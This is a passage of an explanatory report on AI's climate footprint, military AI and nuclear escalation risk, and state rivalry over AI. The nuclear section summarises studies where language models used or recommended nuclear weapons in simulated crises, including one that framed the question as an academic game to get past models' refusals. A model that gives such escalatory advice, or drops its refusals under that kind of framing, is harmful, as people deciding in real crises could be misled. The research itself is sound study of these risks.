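These shares describe the electricity that physically reaches the servers. Technology companies often report cleaner numbers because they count the renewable power they have contracted to buy, perhaps from a solar farm far away. The power bought under these contracts now equals almost half of all data-centre consumption. The contracts can help finance solar and wind farms that nobody would otherwise build, but when a company buys power from an existing farm, other customers may get less of its power.

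The mix of power sources is also changing, in some places toward more coal and gas. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, coal-fired generation in 2025 fell in China but rose in the United States, where gas had become more expensive and federal policy slowed the closure of coal plants. Some American data-centre developers plan to burn gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants by 2030, mostly in the United States. Data-centre companies have also signed agreements, many of them conditional, for 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, the first of which will not run until around 2030.

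The IEA projects that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's power sector. This is somewhat worse than the projection it made in 2025, in which emissions peaked at around 320 million tonnes in 2030 and fell to 300 million by 2035.

### From tonnes to degrees

The warming from CO2 is roughly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives a central estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Ten years of data-centre emissions at the 2035 rate would therefore cause:

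*10 × 0.35 billion tonnes = 3.5 billion tonnes*

*3.5 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C = about 0.0016°C*

With the IPCC's likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C, the estimate for all data centres is between 0.0009 and 0.0022°C. AI would account for about half of that, or somewhat more if its share keeps growing after 2030.

The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported by Evans (2026) in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* on the climate news site Carbon Brief. That is 1,500 times the 0.0016°C from data centres, but the comparison is a little unfair because the 2.4°C includes past warming and the 0.0016°C covers only one decade. If data centres emitted 350 million tonnes every year for the rest of the century, they would add about 0.012°C, still only half a per cent of the total.

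The projection could be much too low, but even if coal plants generated all of the 950 TWh that the IEA expects in 2030, emitting about a kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, a decade of those emissions would cause 0.0043°C of warming. In the agency's 2025 scenario of faster AI adoption, emissions peak at close to 480 million tonnes a year, nearly 1.5 times the peak in its main projection. A decade at that level would cause 0.0022°C of warming.

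The e-mc2.gr article *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* notes that the IEA counts emissions from electricity but not from making the chips, steel and cement for data centres, so these estimates understate AI's footprint, perhaps by a lot. But even if manufacturing doubled the footprint, ten years of data centre emissions would warm the planet by only about 0.003°C.

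Data centres use 20 to 30% of the electricity in some of the regions where they cluster, so they can strain local grids or raise people's electricity bills. Their effect on the climate, however, depends only on how much they add to total global emissions.

### AI in oil and gas

Some uses of AI affect emissions far more than the electricity that runs them. Oil and gas companies use machine learning to interpret seismic surveys, decide where to drill and predict when a pump will fail. If this makes extraction cheaper, companies will extract more.

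In 2019, ExxonMobil announced a partnership with Microsoft to use sensors, cloud computing and AI in the Permian Basin, the large oil field in Texas and New Mexico. The companies said this could expand production by up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so burning that much extra fuel would release nearly 8 million tonnes a year. This is more than 4% of the amount that data centres worldwide now emit, which is around 175 million tonnes a year.

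But the 50,000 barrels was an ambition in a press release, which doesn't show how much of the gain would come from AI and how much from better sensors. The figure also doesn't account for other producers. When one company sells more oil, the price drops a little and some competitors sell less. If half of the additional oil replaced oil from elsewhere, the net increase in emissions would be about 4 million tonnes.

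The IEA's *Digitalization and Energy* (2017) estimated that digital technologies could reduce production costs across the oil and gas industry by 10 to 20% and increase the world's technically recoverable oil and gas by about 5%. These estimates cover much more than AI, and they were published before language models were useful to oil companies. Companies also won't necessarily extract all the oil and gas they could recover.

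There are no good measurements of AI's total effect on fossil fuel extraction, but even a small increase would outweigh the emissions from all the electricity AI uses. The world's energy use emits close to 38 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. If AI increased the burning of fossil fuels by 1%, that would add about 380 million tonnes, more than the IEA expects all data centres to emit in 2035.

### AI that cuts emissions

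AI can also reduce emissions, and some energy savings have been measured in individual buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes an AI system developed at DeepMind that controlled the cooling equipment at two commercial sites. Compared with the existing controls, it saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. These savings are useful, but two sites don't tell us much about the millions of buildings with older equipment, fewer sensors and nobody to install the software.

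Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that AI, if it spread widely, could cut emissions from power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035. That is about nine to fifteen times what the IEA expects data centres to emit in that year. Ten years of cuts at that rate would avoid 0.014 to 0.024°C of warming, if all the emissions are treated as CO2, which is a crude way to handle the methane from cows.

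The estimate is a scenario, and much of it depends on what people choose to do. Meat and dairy account for 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes of it, so more than half of the highest estimate requires AI to help develop substitutes that people will eat instead of meat. AI may well find a better-tasting protein, but people still have to like it and be able to afford it. The 1.8 billion tonnes from the power sector seem easier to achieve, since grid operators already use AI to forecast wind and solar output and to carry more electricity on existing power lines.

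Even there, progress is slow. In an IEA survey, energy companies said a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using more AI. AI systems also need electricity data, but policies that open up this data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The oil industry has the money, the data and a strong commercial motive, so it may adopt AI faster than the people trying to replace oil.

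### The wider economy

If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will use more energy even if they don't use AI. The IEA modelled this with help from OECD economists and found that growth driven by AI could raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%, compared with a world without that growth. Energy demand rises less than economic output because most of the gains go to rich countries and office work, where producing another dollar of income takes relatively little energy.

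If the mix of fuels stayed the same, one to four per cent would mean roughly 0.4 to 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, which is more than data centres would emit at either end of the range. A decade of emissions at the upper end would add about 0.007°C of warming.

The IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, or 3% of what the world's homes, vehicles and businesses consume, if the world overcomes the barriers to wider use.

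Rebound effects would cancel part of the savings. If a factory uses AI to save energy, its products get cheaper and customers buy more of them. The IEA thinks AI could take 3 to 10 percentage points off energy costs in industries such as steel, where profit margins are thin, so even a modest saving could affect sales. With a rebound of 30%, a number chosen only for illustration, the 13 exajoules saved would shrink to about 9.

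Some rebounds can be much larger than the original saving. In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Harb and colleagues (2018) simulated owning a self-driving car by giving thirteen people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, partly because people sent the chauffeur on errands alone. The study was tiny, and the novelty of a chauffeur may have inflated the result, but a self-driving car would have to use 45% less energy per kilometre to cancel out an increase of that size. The extra travel came from saving people time and effort, so a study of the car's energy efficiency alone would have missed it.

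The IEA's numbers can be used to make a rough sum of AI's effects on energy in 2035. The 3% figure implies total consumption of around 430 exajoules, so faster growth would add about 4 to 17 exajoules.

| Effect in 2035 | Exajoules |
|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres | +4 to +5 |
| Growth in the economy due to AI | +4 to +17 |
| Savings from known uses of AI | −13 |
| Total | −5 to +9 |

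The total is rough and could be positive or negative. The table includes data centres that do not run AI, and it does not reduce the savings to account for rebound. It also leaves out any additional oil and gas, whose effect nobody has measured well, and any savings from uses that don't exist yet. Adding Stern and colleagues' estimate to the total would count some of the same improvements twice.

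### How large a factor AI is

The electricity AI uses contributes little to the risk of catastrophic warming. Switching off every data centre in the world for ten years would avoid less than two thousandths of a degree of warming, at enormous economic cost. The IEA has called worries that AI will accelerate climate change "overstated", which is correct as far as electricity is concerned.

Even very small changes in average warming change the odds of an extreme outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that warming by 2100 follows a bell curve centred on 2.4°C, with about two chances in three of falling between 1.8 and 3.0°C. The real curve probably has a longer tail of bad outcomes. In this example, the chance of exceeding 4°C is 0.383%. Adding 0.0016°C raises it to 0.386%, too small a change to affect policy. Stern and colleagues' savings might avoid 0.02°C in a decade, which would lower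 the chance to about 0.35%. Adding 0.1°C would raise it to 0.62%, an increase of more than half. An effect of roughly a tenth of a degree would therefore contribute seriously to the risk. It would take about 220 billion tonnes of CO2, nearly six years of the world's energy emissions at the current rate.

Data centres won't come anywhere near that. AI's effects on oil and gas, energy efficiency and economic growth conceivably could over several decades, but it is unclear whether they will raise or lower emissions overall. The estimates for 2035 suggest that their contribution to catastrophic warming will be modest for at least the next ten years.

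Warming after that depends mainly on government policy. Carbon Brief's coverage of the previous year's outlook, *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, gives warming of 2.9°C by 2100 if governments keep only the policies that are already law. The gap between that and 2.4°C is about three hundred times the warming from a decade of data centres. Spencer and Singh likewise find that energy policy and technology affect energy demand much more than AI does.

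AI's other effects on emissions also depend on policy. If a country enforces a strict limit on total emissions, faster growth or a cheaper way to drill for oil cannot push its emissions above the limit, and AI that saves energy makes the limit easier to meet. Without such a limit, companies will use AI wherever it is profitable, including in oil fields, and will use some of the energy it saves to make and sell more. AI could therefore affect the climate more by changing what voters and governments are willing to do, for instance through false claims about climate science, than by using electricity.

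## Military use of AI and the risk of nuclear escalation

Researchers have to work through the steps from a crisis to a nuclear launch and identify which ones AI changes, because nobody can add up nuclear risk the way the IEA adds up emissions.

No country is publicly known to let AI launch nuclear weapons. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (The News, 2026), an article about the latest yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that AI in nuclear command is thought to do only support work such as maintenance and monitoring. But public information is limited. SIPRI (2026) relied on technical journals, news coverage and industry reports to survey AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States because official policy was so unclear.

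AI in the rest of the armed forces may matter more, because those forces would shape the crisis in which leaders made a nuclear decision. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, SIPRI (2025) calls escalation deliberate if a state intends it, inadvertent if a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental if it follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. AI could contribute to all three types.

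### From sensor to decision

Imagine two nuclear-armed states fighting a border war with ordinary weapons. One of them drives its mobile missile launchers out of their garages, either to fire them or to hide them from an attack it fears. The other side's satellites photograph the launchers, analysts try to work out what the move means, staff officers draw up options, the leader picks one and the armed forces carry it out. AI could affect every step:

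| Step | What AI is for | How it could raise the risk | How it could lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sorting images and sensor data | False signs of an attack | Fewer false alarms |
| Interpretation | Summarising reports, predicting enemy moves | A defensive move looks like an attack | Innocent explanations come up sooner |
| Recommendation | Ranking targets and options | Restrained options get less attention | Staff see options they had missed |
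| Human choice | Supplying what the leader reads | Too much trust, too little time | More time to think |
| Action | Guiding drones and missiles | A strike hits nuclear forces | Fewer strikes go astray |

Armies already use AI for most of this in conventional war, except for the choice itself, which people still formally make. Maven alone covers the first three steps.

A conventional strike can hit nuclear forces because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A state that tried to blind its enemy's conventional forces might appear to be preparing a nuclear first strike. SIPRI considers this confusion more likely if AI makes such operations look more effective.

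### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. The system contained no modern AI, and better software might have prevented the error.

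Machine learning often fails in situations unlike those in its training data. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train warning software on missile tests and simulations. An enemy could also tamper with the data the software receives.

Even an accurate system will produce many false alarms if real attacks are very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any day of a crisis is one in 10,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is:

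*0.0001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = about 9%*

If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50%. The officers on duty would be right to trust the new alarms more, but they might trust them too much. If leaders would have launched in response to 1% of the old system's false alarms but would launch in response to 20% of the new one's, the daily risk of a mistaken launch would double, from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, even though the new system is much more accurate.

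Separate sources of information help officers avoid trusting automated systems too much. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new, and independent ground radar showed no missiles. Software that merges all sensor data into a single picture is convenient, but an officer who sees only that picture can't tell whether the radar and the satellites agree. SIPRI suggests that armies keep redundant sources and train people to challenge AI recommendations.

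### Less time to decide

A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than fifteen minutes. AI can shorten the part of that time spent analyzing the warning. If software confirmed a launch in two minutes instead of six, the president would have four more minutes to think.

AI is more likely to reduce the time leaders have to make decisions in the days before any launch. If one army finds and strikes targets faster, its opponent has to respond faster or lose its forces, and politicians have less opportunity to stop the fighting. The recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis run to 43 hours (Payne, 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). Most of the advisers favoured air strikes on Cuba at first, but after days of argument Kennedy chose a naval blockade. A crisis in which both armies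 struck hundreds of targets on the first day might leave no time for such a change of mind.

The danger depends on how ready a country keeps its nuclear weapons and how many people must agree to launch them. Russia and the United States have missiles they can launch within minutes, before an incoming attack lands. France has no policy of launching on warning, and China and India usually store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime, so these three would need longer to act on a mistake. In Russia, France and the United States, one leader decides whether to launch, while China may require a group to authorise it.

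### Trust in machine advice

A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. SIPRI divides these systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen and those that prescribe what to do. Even a system that only describes a situation can push people towards escalation through its layout and phrasing.

Prediction is an especially risky use of AI. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys the laws of physics. Predicting whether the other side intends to fire it is harder, because intentions leave few reliable traces in the data. Officers who have seen a system do well at the first task may wrongly trust it with the second. They may also trust a system too much because it writes fluent prose, which easily leads people to overestimate what it understands.

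Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without proper scrutiny, is older than modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated US Patriot batteries, whose crews had seconds to overrule them, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

People's trust in AI advice can vary with how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. Training might therefore help, although a little training could be worse than none. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to officers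 in a war.

The evidence from real wars is more worrying but harder to check. Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972, quoted intelligence officers who had used an AI system to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. They said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence.

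The Associated Press (2025) reported in *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* on errors that another Israeli officer had seen. Translation software confused the Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for a payment, and the person checking the translation missed it at first. In some files, the only incriminating evidence was a spreadsheet that turned out to list about 1,000 students taking exams. The officer caught that mistake. The Minab strike in the Iran war showed that investigators can struggle to establish what part AI played even when they know which target list a building was on.

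All these cases come from conventional targeting, where officers work through long lists under pressure. A president considering a nuclear strike would presumably take longer than 20 seconds to decide. But the intelligence that reaches the president will have passed through many junior staff, and a translation error one of them makes might look like an established fact by then.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

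Better tracking could be dangerous even if the software never made a mistake. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, a state that fears AI will expose its hidden missiles and submarines may decide to strike before it loses them.

The chance of finding every submarine depends heavily on the size of the force. Suppose a search finds each submarine at sea half the time, independently of the others. It would find a single submarine 50% of the time, but all of a force of four only 6% of the time. If AI raised the chance of finding each one to 90%, these figures would rise to 90% and 66%. The attacker would still have to sink every submarine almost simultaneously and also destroy the missiles on land.

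SIPRI expects the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain largely survivable in the near term. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. SIPRI thinks worries about increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons are probably one reason China is building more nuclear weapons.

Fear of military AI may lead to nuclear escalation well before the technology works. Geist and Lohn (2018) made this argument in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the think tank RAND that drew on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. They concluded that what a state believes about its rival's AI could matter as much as what the AI can do. A government has no good way to prove that it cannot find a rival's submarines, and it gains some military advantage by leaving the rival unsure.

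Ukraine has used drones with AI to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, both of which belong to Russia's nuclear forces. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists attacks from the air, including by drones, among the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the idea that any attack on nuclear forces leads to nuclear war, but Russia has a large and varied arsenal and lost only a small part of it. Pakistan or North Korea might react differently if they lost a larger share of theirs.

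### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot experiment with real nuclear crises, so they have tested language models in simulated ones. The results, which have produced alarming headlines, vary enormously with the design of the simulation.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a game where a single model ran all eight invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some began arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. No humans played, so the study could not show whether people would have done better.

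*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how models and national security experts played a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, but the differences depended on the model and the instructions. For instance, the models' aggressiveness changed depending on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or directly for the team's actions. Later papers tend to oversimplify this work by citing it as proof that models are more aggressive than experts.

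Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

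At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already drastic move to full nuclear war. No model made a concession, although eight of the options allowed it. Nuclear moves made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.2's opponents mostly predicted restraint, based on its earlier behavior. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 attacked. For an intelligence officer using a model to predict an enemy's next move, this misjudgment should be more troubling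 than the nuclear strikes, because armies already want language models to help with such predictions.

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested the advice that AI models give to states. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which real country was asking for advice. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

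The models picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its responses. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect a fair reading of North Korean strategy or a stereotype, and the study's design leaves no way to tell which. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

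The models were also inconsistent. Their five answers to each escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and would not know that asking again might produce a different one.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made nuclear use as tempting as possible. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, a launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Nine models faced three situations, with 30 runs of each. Some of the launch rates in English were:

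| Model | When losing | When level | When already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other four models launched at least 79% of the time in each situation. The prompt's language strongly affected some models. When Claude Sonnet was already winning, a Japanese prompt cut its launch rate from 40% to zero. In a further test, Touchent gave it an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English alone more than doubled the original 40% rate.

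### What the games can show about governments

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. It launched in every English-language run of Touchent's game. In Payne's game, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% to 100% of runs, depending on whether there was a deadline. In the scenarios by Jensen and colleagues, it recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The rate depends almost entirely on the game, so these numbers cannot be combined into an estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would favour a nuclear strike.

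The designs explain much of the difference. Touchent told the model in its prompt that its leadership expected it to win. In his scenarios, Payne told one side that its opportunity might not come again, and a model quoted that line to justify a nuclear threat. A model that launches under these conditions may simply be playing the game it was given. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and adds that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

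Real leaders have gone through several crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, whereas the models used one in nearly every game. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also suggests that people may have been lucky, and that their restraint might break under enough pressure. Having human experts play the same game, with the same briefings and deadlines, would help show how much of the aggression comes from the models and how much from the rules.

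The games cannot show what a government would do with a model's advice, because a president hears from many people and can ignore a bad recommendation. They also leave out how armies instruct and restrict the models they buy, which is mostly secret. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies. The experiments do establish that a language model's advice can change when someone asks again, adds a deadline or switches language. Allied headquarters in Washington and Tokyo could put the same crisis to the same model and get different answers. This instability is a good reason to keep such advice away from nuclear decisions, whether or not the models are aggressive on average.

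### How AI could lower the risk

People also make terrible decisions in crises, and software could prevent some of them. A program that compared target lists with recent satellite images might have shown that the building in Minab had become a school. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) lists better strategic warning as a benefit of AI, but also lists new vulnerabilities and uncertainty. A state has less reason to panic if it can see that its rival's bombers are still on the ground.

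AI could help with arms control too. Inspectors can't watch every missile base, but software can check far more satellite images than people can, and seismologists already use machine learning to help tell earthquakes from underground explosions. States should be more willing to limit their weapons if they expect to catch a rival that cheats. But software that can count mobile launchers to verify a treaty can also help find them for an attack. Verification works best if it shows how many launchers exist without showing where they all are at any moment.

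Models might also make people more careful. Staff could use them to argue against a planned strike or to rehearse how an opponent might misread a move. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its responses, more than any other model, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use. A model that always recommended restraint wouldn't be a useful check either, because officers would learn to ignore it. An enemy who knew about its restraint could also exploit it, as opponents did with GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without deadlines.

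These benefits are plausible but mostly untested. Nobody has shown in a realistic exercise whether officers make more or fewer escalatory mistakes with AI. The case for using AI to catch false alarms seems strongest, provided it is an additional check and the older systems stay in place. SIPRI warned in an earlier report that nuclear-armed states would be imprudent to rush to adopt military AI, because premature use could cause failures that escalate a crisis to the nuclear level.

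### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. China had previously resisted saying so publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) makes clear that neither country was about to hand its weapons over to AI, so the promise required little of either. It was still useful as a rare agreement between the two on nuclear matters.

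Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some commitment of this kind by August 2026. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An autonomous drone that picks its own target would break the broader rule but might be acceptable under the narrower one.

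*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even for nuclear weapons, where states broadly agree on the principle of human control, SIPRI finds no consensus on how to define it or put it into practice.

Requiring a person to approve every launch protects against false alarms, as long as that person has time, independent information and permission to doubt the machine. Petrov had enough of all three. Requiring human approval does much less to prevent undue trust in the machine, because the person giving approval is the one who trusts it too much. The officers in Gaza who spent 20 seconds reviewing each name were also humans in the loop. A government would need rules about what the reviewer sees and how long a review takes, and perhaps regular drills in which the software is deliberately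 set up to give wrong answers.

Human control does not address the fear of losing missiles and submarines. That fear may be justified, so a leader could decide to strike first even after long and careful thought. Limits on the weapons and sensors that threaten retaliatory forces would help more, but they are much harder to negotiate than a commitment to human control. Talks might at least correct some false beliefs about what a rival can do. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a planned dialogue between the two countries that includes a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. Such a channel could also help after a malfunction that looked like an attack.

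A law that reserves the decision to launch nuclear weapons for the president keeps a human in the loop, but it does not give a president who has six minutes to decide any more time. Russia and the United States could gain hours by taking missiles off high alert, whether or not they use AI, though each would worry that the other might return its missiles to high alert first.

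## Rivalry between states over AI

Competition over AI could push two countries towards war even if neither used AI in its armed forces. A government may rush its own projects, cut off a rival's supplies or attack the rival's data centres because of what it thinks AI will soon be able to do, even if it is wrong.

### Why racing makes teams careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

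A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to that team, so it gains about 0.008. But in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now one percentage point higher, a loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same reason to do so. Both stop cutting at 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster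 is 50%.

With more teams, if nobody knows anyone's skill, the result is:

*safety = range of skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams)*

(Safety cannot exceed 1.) Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by being reckless. A wider range of skill makes it safer, since cutting corners then does less to decide who wins. With a range of 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

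| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' skill. The most skilled team then always wins, but it has to cut safety far enough to discourage the runner-up. With an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead in skill, so a team that is ahead by 0.1 has a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

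More teams don't always increase the danger. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, having more teams can be safer, because the winner is more likely to be skilled enough not to need shortcuts.

There is some evidence of this pressure among companies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change.

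### How states differ from the teams

Armstrong and colleagues were writing about very powerful AI, but an army can also cut corners on an ordinary targeting system to deploy it before a rival does. The paper's percentages depend on invented inputs, however, and several of its assumptions don't hold for states.

The race model has one finish line and one winner. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* instead describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI, so managing risk well could be an advantage. If these accounts are right, coming second is bearable and states have less reason to be reckless.

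A disaster need not hurt everyone equally, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that equal harm is an assumption. Faulty military software might mainly endanger the country that uses it, which would encourage caution. If the harm is shared, even an enormous disaster may not deter anyone. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. A government that expects its rival to go ahead anyway may think that holding back would make it little safer.

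Unlike the teams in the model, states can also negotiate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is instead a trust dilemma, in which racing would be so dangerous that each country would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. This matters for policy because better inspections could solve a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties or rewards.

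The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees with the model about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. She argues in her essay in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and so assume the worst. She would prefer a faster and more open race. Both claims could be true, because the model leaves out war. A country may skimp on testing if it knows that a rival is close behind, but it may attack if it cannot tell how close the rival is.

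### Chips made in Taiwan

One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips and of chipmaking machines to China, though it has changed the rules several times.

A war over Taiwan would probably stop the island's chip factories, which would greatly harm both China and the United States. That gives China a reason not to attack and the United States a reason to defend the island. But export controls weaken China's reason for restraint, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy, the less it loses if production stops. A Chinese leader who believed that AI would soon give the United States a decisive advantage might even welcome a halt in production.

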